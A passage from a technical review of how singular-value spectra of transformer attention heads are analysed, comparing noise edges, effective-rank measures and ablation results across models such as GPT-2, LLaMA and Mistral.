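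$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\left(\beta S + \sqrt{e^{\beta^2} - 1 - \beta^2}\; W\right),$$

where S is the matrix of random scores, W is independent Gaussian noise and β sets how strongly the softmax responds to the scores. S is built from a product of two random matrices, and this widens the bulk.

The correction is moderate. With β = 1 and text length, model width and head dimension all equal to 1,000, the corrected bulk ends at a singular value of about 0.095, compared with 0.083 under independence. The largest singular value is still close to 1, so it is about 10 times the edge of the bulk instead of 12. In simulations, Hayase and colleagues also saw a few extra outliers that their model doesn't produce. They suspect that the softmax's nonlinearity causes them but leave the question open.

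None of this gives a null model for QK or OV matrices. Their entries can be negative, their rows don't have to sum to one, and an untrained head's QK matrix has no comparable gap. Training can even remove the gap from an attention matrix. In a perfect previous-token head, every token puts all its attention on the one before it (the first attends to itself), so all but two of the T singular values equal 1. By the largest-ratio rule, an untrained head would look far more specialised than this one.

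In weight matrices, a gap can also appear after the learning it is supposed to reflect. Xu trained small transformers on a balanced-brackets task and on translating simple commands into actions, and tracked the ratio $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ of a query matrix. In the six runs with weight decay, the ratio was between 1.02 and 1.19 when accuracy on unseen examples first passed 95%. By the end of training, it had risen to between 1,756 and 3,187 for brackets and between 6 and 12 for commands. The six runs without weight decay never generalised, and their ratios stayed below 1.2, about the same as those of the successful runs when they first solved the task. Xu attributes the later gap to continued weight decay, which shrank the second singular value towards zero.

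## What do effective-rank measures count, and how far apart do the rules land?

Effective-rank measures summarise the spectrum in one number, usually fractional, whereas noise edges and gap rules pick a point in the spectrum and keep what lies above it. The number equals k when k directions share the energy equally and the others have none. Three of these measures are in common use, and they can give very different results on the same head.

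### Three measures from one family

Write $p_i = \sigma_i^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$ for the share of a matrix's energy in direction i. The measures are

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{1}{p_1}, \qquad \text{participation ratio} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}, \qquad \text{entropy rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big).$$

The stable rank is the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) presents it as a more robust substitute for ordinary rank, which a tiny change to a matrix can alter. If every singular value is half the one before, the matrix has full rank but its stable rank is at most 4/3.

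The participation ratio is one divided by the probability that two units of energy drawn at random come from the same direction. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, call it a soft count, because a new direction with very little energy barely changes it but raises the ordinary rank by one.

The entropy rank is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares. The entropy measures how hard it is to predict which direction a random unit of energy comes from, and the exponential converts it into the number of equally strong directions that would have the same entropy.

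Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, shows that all three belong to one family, the exponentials of Rényi entropies:

$$N_q = \Big(\sum_i p_i^q\Big)^{1/(1-q)} .$$

The order q sets how much weight the strong directions get. Order 0 counts every nonzero direction equally, which gives the ordinary rank. The limit as q approaches 1 gives the entropy rank, order 2 gives the participation ratio, and the limit as q goes to infinity gives the stable rank. Ecologists have long used the same family to estimate the effective number of species in a habitat, where q determines how much rare species count.

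$N_q$ never increases with q, so the measures always come out in the same order:

$$\text{stable rank} \le \text{participation ratio} \le \text{entropy rank} \le \text{rank}.$$

The first inequality holds because no share exceeds $p_1$, so $\sum p_i^2 \le p_1$. The second holds because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. All four numbers are equal only when all the nonzero singular values are equal. Reporting only the stable rank will therefore almost always make a head look simpler than reporting only the entropy rank.

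### Squared or unsquared?

Roy and Vetterli introduced the entropy rank in *The Effective Rank* (2007) because they wanted a version of rank that numerical methods could minimise. They used shares of the singular values, $\sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$, instead of shares of energy. Leaving out the square shrinks the differences between strong and weak directions, so the unsquared version is never lower than the squared one.

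The squared version has a more direct meaning for an attention head. If the inputs to an OV matrix have no preferred direction, the variance of its output along $u_i$ is proportional to $\sigma_i^2$. Roy and Vetterli interpret their measure using random vectors whose variances are the singular values, so applying their definition to the covariance of the head's output gives the squared version.

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) compares GPT-2's attention matrices on texts of 1,024 tokens with simplified ones built only from the singular values of the attention scores. The real matrices look far more concentrated by median stable rank (1.18 versus 27.51) but less concentrated by median entropy rank (314 versus 95). The 314 almost certainly comes from unsquared singular values. A matrix of this size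 with a stable rank of 1.18 has 85% of its energy in one direction, so its entropy rank computed from squared singular values can't exceed about 4.4.

Published names are an unreliable guide to which formula was used:

- *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) applies Roy and Vetterli's formula to the singular values of weight matrices, but to the covariance of a model's features. One name therefore covers the unsquared version in the first case and the squared version in the second.
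- *Transformer Geometry Observatory TGO-I* (2026) computes "stable rank" from squared covariance eigenvalues, which are fourth powers of the data's singular values.
- *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) gives the name "participation ratio" to the squared entropy rank.
- Lee uses "effective rank" for the number of directions that hold 90% of the energy, and *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses it for the number that hold 99%.

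### An effective rank doesn't select directions

A participation ratio of 20 doesn't justify keeping a head's top 20 directions and discarding the other 44. Chun and colleagues cite earlier research in which the top directions, up to the number given by the participation ratio, typically held 70–80% of the variance, but this is only an empirical tendency. Very different spectra can also have the same participation ratio. It is 2 for a head with two equal singular values and 62 zeros, and also for a head with one squared singular value of 151 and 63 equal to 1, although the second head has one dominant direction and no natural reason to keep another.

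Del Giudice stresses that these measures don't separate signal from noise, and gives an example from personality research. A questionnaire completed by 617,180 Americans scored 30 narrow traits, which its designers had grouped under five broad ones. The entropy rank of the correlations between the 30 traits was 17.5. A factor analyst who took 17.5 as an estimate of the number of underlying factors would have been badly misled.

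Removing a direction can raise the stable rank. Ipsen and Saibaba prove that deleting a column can have this effect. Ablating a head's strongest direction can too, because the energy that remains, though smaller, is spread more evenly. A researcher who measured the stable rank after removing a learned direction could wrongly conclude that the head had become more complex.

### What an untrained head scores

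None of these measures gives 64 for an untrained GPT-2 head, because random singular values are not all equal. The baseline for the participation ratio follows from the equation that Burda and colleagues give for products of random matrices. With the squared singular values of a random QK matrix scaled to average one, the average of their squares is 1 + 2c, where c is $d_h/d$. The participation ratio is therefore

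$$\frac{d_h}{1+2c},$$

or about 55 for GPT-2 small.

Chun and colleagues found a rule that explains where the missing nine directions go. They consider a large matrix with a true participation ratio of γ, from which a researcher sees only P rows and Q columns. The participation ratio of the visible part is then roughly

$$\left(\frac1P + \frac1Q + \frac1\gamma\right)^{-1}.$$

Setting P = Q = 768 and γ = 64 also gives 55. The 1/P and 1/Q terms come from the slight overlaps among random query vectors and among random key vectors, which would vanish only if the residual stream were infinitely wide.

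The same random-matrix equation gives a baseline for the entropy rank, and dividing $d_h$ by the noise edge for squared singular values gives one for the stable rank:

| Measure | GPT-2 small ($d_h$ = 64) | LLaMA-3-8B ($d_h$ = 128) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 31 | 81 |
| Participation ratio | 55 | 120 |
| Entropy rank | 59 | 124 |

An untrained GPT-2 head would have a stable rank of 31 and an entropy rank of 59, out of a maximum of 64, so a stable rank of 31 isn't evidence that a head uses only half its capacity. A practitioners' guide, *B02 — Effective Rank*, treats an entropy rank close to the head dimension as a sign that the head "uses full capacity" and may combine several features, but an untrained head would also fit that description. The guide does warn that a head with a low rank may be irrelevant to a task and that one with a high rank may be critical.

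### Do larger models have more concentrated heads?

Angerami's *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads* measures the participation ratio of every head's QK matrix in 14 models and divides it by the head dimension. In GPT-2 small, most heads are close to the random baseline, and the lowest values are mainly in the early layers. In the larger models, the values are systematically below the baseline. Angerami concludes that these models have fewer effective directions per head and suggests that their heads are more specialised.

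Larger models tend to have higher baselines, so they would tend to score higher if training had no effect. They actually score lower, which makes the trend more convincing. When the heads divide the residual stream's width evenly, c is one over the number of heads per layer, so the baseline as a share of $d_h$ depends only on that number. The head counts in *Weight Distributions in Transformer Attention Heads* give baselines of 0.86 for GPT-2 small, 0.93 for GPT-2 XL, 0.94 for LLaMA 3.1 8B, 0.80 for the smallest Pythia model and 0.95 for the largest. Pythia-1B is an exception because it has only eight heads per layer, and a low score there could partly reflect its baseline of 0.80.

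The claim about fewer directions per head is weaker, because many of the larger models also have larger heads. A 128-dimensional head with a share of 0.5 has a participation ratio of 64, which is more than an untrained GPT-2 head has. A low share also doesn't imply that a few directions dominate. If half of a head's singular values were near zero and the rest were equal, its share would be 0.5, but no direction would dominate. This may happen in practice, since Angerami found extremely small singular values in GPT-2 medium and some Pythia models, and these might belong to inactive directions.

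The post also uses "eigenvalues" inconsistently, which leaves some doubt about which participation ratio Angerami used. In its plots, the largest eigenvalue grows roughly in proportion to the typical size of the matrix's entries, as an unsquared singular value would. A squared singular value would grow with the square of the entry size. For unsquared values, GPT-2 small's baseline is about 61 instead of 55. The comparison with random matrices still holds if Angerami computed the simulated baseline the same way.

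A head can have strong directions even when its participation ratio is near the baseline. Adding one direction with twice the typical singular value to an otherwise random head lowers the participation ratio only from 55 to 50, even though that direction is well above the noise edge. Angerami suggests that GPT-2's attention patterns are hard to interpret because most heads have no single dominant direction, but researchers have identified the roles of many GPT-2 small heads, including the name movers, without needing one direction to dominate.

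Effective rank also changes during training. In a follow-up post, *Training Dynamics of Transformer Attention Heads*, Angerami tracks the stable rank of all 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B, where the random baseline is about 68 out of 128. Stable rank drops suddenly early in training, usually reaches its lowest point before step 20,000, and then partly recovers. If a low stable rank meant that a head was specialised, many heads would be more specialised early in training than at the end.

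### One head under every rule

Suppose a GPT-2-sized head has squared singular values of 16, 8 and 4, followed by sixty-one equal to 1. The total energy is 89.

| Rule | Result | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| Noise edge for a product | 3 | Directions stronger than an untrained head would be expected to have |
| Largest ratio | 3 | The position of the steepest relative drop |
| Stable rank | 5.6 | Total energy relative to the strongest direction |
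| Participation ratio | 20 | Equal directions that would give the same chance of two energy units coinciding |
| Entropy rank | 42 | Equal directions that would make the source of energy as unpredictable |
| 90% of energy | 56 | Directions needed to rebuild the matrix with at most 10% squared error |
| Entropy rank, unsquared | 61 | The same as entropy rank, but for shares of strength instead of energy |

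If the ones are noise, the noise edge for squared singular values is 2.04, and three values exceed it. The stable rank is 89/16. The participation ratio is 89² divided by 397, the sum of the squares of all 64 values. The 90% rule requires 80.1 of the 89 units of energy. The first three directions hold 28 units, so reaching 80.1 takes 53 more directions.

Rules from earlier sections add to the spread. The rebuilt parallel analysis keeps three directions, because its cutoff is about 1.6 and the third singular value is 2. A top-five rule keeps five, although the last two are arbitrary choices from 61 directions with equal singular values. The first singular value is only 1.4 times the second, so someone looking for a single dominant operation would probably not find one.

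One researcher could therefore call this head three-dimensional after counting the directions that stand out from noise, while another could say it uses nearly all of its 64 dimensions after measuring how widely its energy or strength is spread. Both calculations would be correct. The three outliers hold only 31% of the energy, so calling the head three-dimensional treats the other 69% as irrelevant to its function, and the spectrum can't show whether that is true.

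This head's "effective rank" depends on the definition used. It would be 42 in the practitioners' guide, 61 under Roy and Vetterli's definition, 56 in Lee's usage and 64 with a 99% cutoff. Mixing conventions can also hide the outliers. The head's participation ratio is 55 on unsquared singular values, and the baseline for squared values is also 55, so a researcher who compared the two would conclude that the head was indistinguishable from noise.

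Most of the disagreement comes from the 61 weak directions. Without them, the stable rank would be 1.8, the participation ratio 2.3 and the entropy rank 2.6. Halving the energy of each weak direction would cut the participation ratio from 20 to about 10 without changing the outliers. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a similar effect in estimates of how many dimensions a model's token representations occupy, where noise spread evenly over all directions raises the participation ratio towards the full width.

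The flat bulk is an idealisation, since random singular values vary and trained ones may follow some other pattern. The next table keeps the three outliers but spreads the other 61 squared values as in a random QK matrix, with the same average of one. The last column is for a random matrix with no outliers.

| Rule | Flat bulk | Random bulk | Random matrix only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise edge for a product | 3 | 3 | usually 0 |
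| Largest ratio | 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | arbitrary |
| Stable rank | 5.6 | 5.6 | 31 |
| Participation ratio | 20 | 19 | 55 |
| Entropy rank | 42 | 40 | 59 |
| 90% of energy | 56 | 48 | 52 |
| Entropy rank, unsquared | 61 | 59 | 63 |

The largest-ratio rule becomes unreliable because the biggest random value is usually close to 2. The first three ratios of squared values are then all about 2, so which one is largest is random. The 90% rule's count changes by eight directions although the outliers are the same. With a flat bulk, the 90% rule counts more directions in the head with three strong directions than in a head that has learned nothing.

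With a random bulk, the three outliers lower the stable rank to 18% of its baseline, the participation ratio to 35% and the entropy rank to 68%. The 90% count and the unsquared entropy rank stay above 90% of their baselines, so a researcher who relied on either could easily miss three directions that the noise edge detects.

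## Do the directions below the noise edge do any work?

A spectrum alone can't show whether a model needs the directions below the noise edge, because that depends on how the model behaves without them. The usual test is ablation, which involves setting some singular values to zero, rebuilding the matrix and measuring what the model can no longer do. Dewage and colleagues ablated singular values on both sides of their edge, and at first sight the results suggest that the outliers above it matter more.

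### Deleting directions above and below the edge

They ran ablations on four of their 11 models. They zeroed either every singular value above the edge or a random selection below it in the stacked query, key, value and output matrices. The random selection was usually the same size as the set above the edge. They then tested the models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a scene in HellaSwag, the better way to do a physical task in PIQA, and the answers to exam questions in MMLU. Guessing scores about 0.25 on HellaSwag and MMLU and 0.5 on PIQA.

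| Model | Singular values deleted | HellaSwag | MMLU | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | All 112,458 above the edge | 0.814 → 0.256 | 0.627 → 0.269 | 0.823 → 0.508 |
| LLaMA-1-7B | 139,423 below the edge | 0.761 → 0.754 | 0.352 → 0.292 | 0.793 → 0.791 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 186,273 below the edge | 0.760 → 0.710 | 0.458 → 0.329 | 0.790 → 0.752 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 47,676 below the edge, output matrices only | 0.821 → 0.789 | 0.660 → 0.606 | 0.812 → 0.797 |
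| LLaMA-3-8B | 7,013 below the edge, value matrices only | 0.821 → 0.649 | 0.660 → 0.254 | 0.812 → 0.779 |

Without its outliers, Mistral-7B does little better than guessing. Dewage and colleagues conclude that the outliers hold most, but not all, of what the attention layers learned. But they never deleted both kinds of direction from all four matrices of the same model, so the comparison is between Mistral without its outliers and the older LLaMA models without their other directions.

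The MMLU losses below the edge are also larger than they look, because LLaMA-2-7B started only 0.208 above guessing. It lost 0.129, or 62% of that margin, compared with 10% of its margin on HellaSwag.

The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that the bulk is noise. Deleting about 219 of the 1,024 value directions in each layer, all below the edge, lowered LLaMA-3-8B's MMLU score from 0.660 to the level of guessing but did much less harm on PIQA. MMLU is usually scored by the letter the model picks, and the other two tests by the probability it assigns to the text of each answer, so the model may have lost the ability to match answers to letters rather than the knowledge. The scores for science, humanities, social science and other subjects all fell to about 0.25, which fits either explanation. Dewage and colleagues note that a fuller study would average over several random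 selections.

### Recomputing the edge

These results depend on where the edge lies, and by the earlier calculation, Dewage and colleagues' cutoff for a square matrix is about a third of the true edge. Their noise estimate would be right if the median squared singular value lay midway between the two ends of the Marchenko–Pastur range. The median is close to that midpoint in a long, thin random matrix, but only about a third of it in a square one, where many singular values are close to zero.

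Dewage and colleagues do not report the following extension of that calculation. It again assumes that they used the standard formula for the edge.

Now take a square matrix of pure noise, scaled so that its squared singular values average one. The singular values then follow a quarter-circle curve, which Nait Saada and colleagues use for the bulk of an attention matrix. Its density is $\sqrt{4-x^2}/\pi$ between 0 and 2. The cutoff, twice the median squared singular value, is 1.306, or 1.143 for the singular values themselves. The share of singular values above it, and the share of energy they hold, are

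$$\frac1\pi\int_{1.143}^{2}\!\sqrt{4-x^2}\,dx \approx 0.314, \qquad \frac1\pi\int_{1.143}^{2}\!x^2\sqrt{4-x^2}\,dx \approx 0.72 .$$

A random 4,096-by-4,096 matrix would therefore show about 1,288 "outliers" with 72% of the energy. The same calculation works for the other shapes:

| Matrix | Size | Outliers per layer: reported | Outliers: noise alone | Energy: reported | Energy: noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
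| LLaMA-2-7B queries | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,519 | 1,288 | 88% | 72% |
| LLaMA-2-7B values | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,392 | 1,288 | 79% | 72% |
| LLaMA-3-8B keys | 1,024 × 4,096 | 341 | 138 | 75% | 25% |
| LLaMA-3-8B values | 1,024 × 4,096 | 219 | 138 | 43% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B values | 256 × 1,536 | 27 | 26 | 18% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B keys | 128 × 896 | 44 | 11 | 71% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B values | 128 × 896 | 13 | 11 | 16% | 15% |

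The value matrices of the two smaller Qwen models match the noise columns almost exactly, which also suggests that the assumed formula was used for these models.

Matrix shape alone could explain why the value matrices have fewer outliers in LLaMA-3-8B than in LLaMA-2-7B. The reported count falls by a factor of 6.4, and the count for pure noise in the same two shapes would fall by a factor of more than nine. Shape also mostly explains why query matrices have the most outliers. In the models that don't share heads, the counts for queries and keys are nearly equal (299 and 296 in OPT-125M, for example). The counts differ greatly only where the key matrix is much smaller than the query matrix.

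Comparisons between matrices of the same shape are more reliable. In LLaMA-3-8B and all three Qwen models, the keys have far more energy above the cutoff than the values. Query matrices also have slightly more outliers than output matrices of the same size. The reported decline in the outliers' share of the energy from early layers to late ones can't come from shape either, because each type of matrix has the same shape in every layer of a model.

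Dewage and colleagues found, without using the noise edge, that some residual-stream coordinates have unusually large weights in multiple layers. Coordinate 1512 of LLaMA-2-7B, for instance, stands out in the output matrices of all 32 layers. Their table of unusually large single weights seems to be mislabelled, though. Its count for LLaMA-2-7B's queries, 48,599, is the number of spectral outliers per layer multiplied by 32. For LLaMA-3-8B's queries, the table lists 49,133 large weights, but the ablation zeroed 883,337.

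Correcting the edge affects the two kinds of ablation differently. Directions below a cutoff that is too low are also below the correct one, so the damage from deleting value directions in LLaMA-3-8B is still evidence against the idea that the bulk is noise. The Mistral result is harder to interpret because the deletion removed 1,511 of the 4,096 query directions in each layer, and noise alone would put 1,288 above the cutoff used. The result shows that the model can't lose the stronger third of its query directions and similar groups from the other matrices all at once, but not that the few directions above the correct edge would be enough.

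### Matching by count or by energy

Comparing equal numbers of strong and weak directions favours the strong ones. The example head from the discussion of effective rank has squared singular values of 16, 8 and 4, followed by sixty-one values of 1. Deleting the three strongest directions removes 28 units of energy. A count-matched deletion of three weak directions removes only 3 units, so an energy-matched deletion must remove 28 weak directions.

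Matching by count tests whether a strong direction matters more than a weak one. If inputs had no preferred direction, the strong one usually would, because it changes the output more. Matching by energy makes the average change equal for such inputs, so it tests whether strong directions matter more than their strength implies.

By a rough estimate from the reported averages, the outliers in LLaMA-2-7B hold 79–88% of the energy in each of the four matrices, while deleting the same number of directions below the edge removed only about 7–11%. It would be surprising if deletions that remove such different amounts of energy did equal harm.

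Energy doesn't explain the damage to LLaMA-3-8B's value matrices, though. Deletion removed about 15% of their energy, compared with about 8% for the output matrices, but the MMLU loss was seven and a half times as large. Each value head in this model serves four query heads, which may be part of the reason.

Another possible reason is that the strength of a direction in $W_V$ says little about its strength in the OV matrix. Suppose a toy head has

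$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The OV matrix is the identity, so its two directions are equally strong. Deleting the weaker direction of $W_V$ removes 0.01% of the energy of $W_V$ but half the energy of the OV matrix. Real heads are unlikely to be this lopsided, but an ablation meant to test a head's weak directions should delete them from the QK or OV matrix rather than from $W_V$ alone.

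Zeroing a value direction can also remove a constant from the head's output. Attention weights sum to one, so if every token has the same component along some value direction, that direction contributes the same vector whatever the head attends to. Later layers can come to depend on that vector as they would on a bias. Replacing the component with its average over many texts would keep the constant and remove only what varies between tokens.

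Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, matched by energy. They deleted the strongest 1% of directions, or two out of 128 for a typical head, in selected layers of four models with up to 14 billion parameters. As a control they used random directions with the same total energy. The scores below are averages over five reasoning benchmarks, for deletions from the query and key weights only:

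| Model | Intact | Strongest 1% deleted | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.9 | 35.1 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66.2 | 38.8 | 62.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.3 | 34.2 | 54.0 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 54.2 | 32.0 | 51.6 |

The strongest directions matter more than their energy alone would imply. Shihab and colleagues also ran a control that matched the size of the activations and the variance of the attention scores to within about 3%, and it too preserved most of the reasoning ability. They chose the layers in advance for their unusually concentrated spectra, so heads with flatter spectra might respond differently.

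Their experiment also shows why the choice of matrix matters. When they deleted the top directions of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ separately, only 44–52% of the resulting change to the QK matrix lay in that matrix's own top directions. Editing $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to target the QK matrix's top directions raised the share to 72–79% and did more damage, lowering Llama-3.1-8B's score to 32.4.

However, a random direction mixes strong and weak directions, and much of it may lie where the text hardly varies, so removing one is different from removing a weak direction. The most direct test of whether only a head's outliers matter is to delete everything below the edge and keep the rest, which neither experiment does. For the example head, this would delete 61 directions with 69% of the energy. If the head still did its job, a description based on the remaining three directions would be justified for that job.

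### One tenth of the spectrum at a time

Staats and colleagues divided the spectrum more finely, sorting the singular values of each matrix in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model into ten equal groups. They then zeroed one group in every matrix of a given type, such as the query matrices, and measured how much the model's perplexity rose on text from books.

Deleting the largest tenth of the singular values did the most damage. In the query, key and value matrices, smaller singular values also contributed, but their contribution shrank with their size. The output matrices were less sensitive to deletion overall. This is roughly what one would expect if a direction's importance increased with its singular value, with no sharp cutoff below which directions stop mattering.

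The exceptions came from the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers. In two of their matrices, deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values did more harm than deleting a tenth from the middle of the spectrum. The same matrices had singular values below the range that the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts. In the final version of the paper, Staats and colleagues report that deleting values outside the predicted range, at either end, raises perplexity far more than deleting values inside it.

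Unless the matrix is square, the noise range also has a lower edge. A random 1,024-by-4,096 matrix has no squared singular values below about a quarter of the average. If a trained matrix of that shape has smaller ones, training has probably weakened those directions relative to the others. Llama-8B's key and value matrices had such values in some layers. A random GPT-2 QK matrix also has a lower edge, so an unusually weak direction can be evidence of learning there too, but any rule that keeps only the strongest directions will discard it.

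Staats and colleagues also compared the weights with the data. For each matrix they computed the covariance of its inputs on real text, whose eigenvectors $f_j$ are the independent directions along which those inputs vary. They then measured how closely each singular vector $v_k$ matched the nearest one:

$$O_k = \max_j\,(v_k \cdot f_j).$$

Chance gives a score of about 0.12 in a 768-dimensional space. Singular vectors outside the Marchenko–Pastur range often scored much higher (above 0.5 in one of BERT's feed-forward matrices), while those inside it scored lower. In Pythia, the strong directions began to align within the first 1,000 training steps, but the weak directions in one feed-forward matrix aligned only late in training.

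This is good evidence that training shaped both ends of the spectrum, but it doesn't show that both ends affect the output much. The score takes the best match over all the eigenvectors, including those along which the text hardly varies. A weak singular vector could score highly by matching one of these, but it would then contribute almost nothing to the output. The ablations are therefore more informative, and for attention matrices they mostly show that weaker directions matter less.

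### How a weak direction can decide the outcome

Weilun Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, studies a case where a direction's importance doesn't follow its strength. The unembedding is the matrix that turns the final residual vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. In ten models, Xu replaced the residual vector's component along the weakest 5% of the unembedding's directions with its average, and compared this with changes of equal length in random directions.

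The changes along the weak directions moved the scores less, as their small singular values imply, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities and the next-word loss several times as much as the random changes did. After "She poured the milk into the", for example, "cup" and "glass" are both likely, so raising one score slightly and lowering the other can reverse the choice. The same shift between two implausible words has almost no effect. Singular values weight the whole vocabulary equally, and the weak directions contained a large share of the difference between the two leading candidates.

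The average effect came largely from a minority of documents. Probabilities changed more than under the random controls in only 47–68% of documents, depending on the model, and a tenth of the documents accounted for most of the excess loss. In that tenth, an unusually large share of the difference between the two leading candidates lay along the weak directions.

An attention head also passes its scores through a softmax, so something similar could happen in a QK matrix. Suppose the strong directions give two names equal scores and every other token a much lower one. A weak direction that adds 1 to the first name's score and subtracts 1 from the second's would change the attention split from 50–50 to 88–12. On the indirect-object task, that could determine which name the model outputs. Weilun Xu's experiments covered only the unembedding, though, and did not test whether its weakest directions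 fall below a noise edge.

### Before or after fine-tuning

Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether small singular values matter. Hsu and colleagues reported in 2022 that compressing a language model by dropping them could remove something essential. Sharma, Ash and Misra reported in 2023 that dropping them from selected layers could improve performance. Staats and colleagues attribute the disagreement to fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned their models before dropping the small singular values, whereas Sharma and colleagues did no additional fine-tuning.

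To test this explanation, Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions and deleted some of its singular values either before or after fine-tuning. Deleting the smallest tenth before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the range of five ordinary runs, but deleting the smallest tenth afterwards lowered accuracy sharply. Deleting the largest tenth hurt accuracy in either order.

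Part of this difference may come from repair, because a model can rebuild what it lost only if fine-tuning follows the deletion. Comparing deletions from different parts of the spectrum, all made after fine-tuning, avoids this problem. Staats and colleagues found in that comparison that the smallest tenth of the singular values could be the third most influential of the ten, so lack of repair can't be the whole explanation, and fine-tuning does seem to store something in weak directions.

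How long the small singular values matter may depend on the training. *Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, a personal project on a smaller version of BERT, reports that the smallest singular values were critical early in fine-tuning but mattered less as it continued. Staats and colleagues also warn that pruning a model after alignment training could undo the alignment, but they are extrapolating from an experiment on a question-answering task.

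The gains that Sharma and colleagues found don't prove that the deleted directions were noise. *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance* (2026) suggests that such deletions may suppress competing associations or distracting alternatives. If so, the deleted directions had an effect, but one that was unhelpful for that particular test. Shihab and colleagues also saw a small gain after deleting weak directions, but only when they scaled up the remaining ones to restore the matrix's original size, so they don't treat the gain as a benefit of the deletion.

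The order of the two steps matters to a researcher studying heads because most widely used chat models have been fine-tuned. A cutoff that loses little in the original model could lose more in the fine-tuned version, even if the two spectra look much alike. But the BERT experiment deleted directions from attention and feed-forward layers together, so it can't show how much of the loss came from the heads.

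### Layers that stay random

A noise edge can at best detect whether training has changed a direction's strength. In an appendix, Staats and colleagues show that a network can depend on weights that training never changed. They trained two small image classifiers on CIFAR-10. The first trained normally and reached 53.5% accuracy. They froze the first two layers of the second at their random starting values, and it still reached 46%.

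They then deleted singular values from the first two layers until they had removed 80% of the total (the plain sum, not the sum of squares). The normal network still scored 50%, while the network with frozen layers fell to chance. The frozen layers contained only noise by any spectral test, but the later layers had learned to use the particular mixture of pixels that those random weights produced.

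A related experiment trained all the layers, but rescaled the output so that tiny changes to the weights were enough to fit the data. The network's weights stayed close to their initial values, and it reached 44% accuracy, compared with 53% for a normal network. Deleting the smallest 20% of singular values significantly reduced the rescaled network's accuracy, but barely changed the normal network's.

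These are small classifiers without attention heads, and large language models move much further from their starting weights. The weak directions were also dispensable in the normal networks. But the same dependence could arise in a transformer. If an OV matrix happened to start with a weak direction that carried useful information, later layers could learn to use it without the head changing. The direction would stay inside the noise range, yet deleting it would damage the model.

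## Does the low rank come from the weights or from the text?

A singular value measures how strongly a head would respond to an input along a given direction, but real text may rarely produce such inputs. A head whose weights look high-rank can therefore use only a few directions on real text. Lee measured rank both in the weights and on text for GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2-1B, LLaMA-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Mistral-7B, which have 2,928 heads in total.

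### Two spectra for each head

For the weights, Lee decomposed each head's QK matrix. For use, Lee ran the models on 256-token passages from Dickens, Darwin, Shakespeare, the King James Bible and Adam Smith, and recorded each head's 256-by-256 table of attention scores. Lee then subtracted each row's average, which the softmax would cancel anyway, and decomposed the result. These are the median numbers of components that three of the models needed:

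| Energy kept | GPT-2: QK matrix | GPT-2: scores | LLaMA-3.2-1B: QK matrix | LLaMA-3.2-1B: scores | Mistral-7B: QK matrix | Mistral-7B: scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 2 | 29 | 5 | 50 | 5 |
| 90% | 49 | 2 | 38 | 8 | 66 | 10 |
| 95% | 55 | 4 | 44 | 13 | 80 | 17 |
| 99% | 61 | 18 | 54 | 23 | 102 | 38 |

In all five models, the 90% cutoff requires 38 to 75 components for the QK matrix and 2 to 11 for the scores. Lee concludes that the compressibility of attention is "a property of the data".

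The weights need more components than the scores at every cutoff, but how many more depends on the cutoff. In GPT-2, the weights need about 25 times as many components as the scores at a 90% cutoff and 3.4 times as many at 99%. A typical GPT-2 head works in two dimensions if the cutoff is 80% or 90%, but in 18 if it is 99%.

An approximation that keeps 90% of the energy in the scores can also misplace more than 10% of the attention. When Lee kept ten components, which hold 90–98% of the energy depending on the model, the median head sent 16–23% of its attention to the wrong tokens in an average row and 45–66% in the worst row. The softmax is exponential, so a modest error in a high score can move a lot of attention.

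Short texts lower the number of components needed for the scores, but not by this much. By a rough calculation, a random 64-dimensional head applied to 256 random vectors would still need about 40. Lee's tables also include pairs that these models never use, where the key token comes after the query token. In a companion paper, *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026), Lee removed those pairs, and the share of energy in the top ten components fell from 94% to 85%, averaged over three small models. Some of that fall may be only because a half-empty table is harder to approximate.

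### Are the weights flat?

Lee describes the weight spectrum as "flat in every case" and infers that each head has roughly equal capacity in all its directions. Lee gives no random baseline, but the random-matrix equation behind the noise edge for a QK matrix provides one. It gives the approximate number of directions that an untrained head would need for 90% of its energy:

| Model | Untrained head | Trained head, as Lee measured it |
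|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 51 or 52 of 64 | 49 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 54 of 64 | 38 |
| The three models with $d_h$ = 128 | 105 to 109 of 128 | 66 to 75 |

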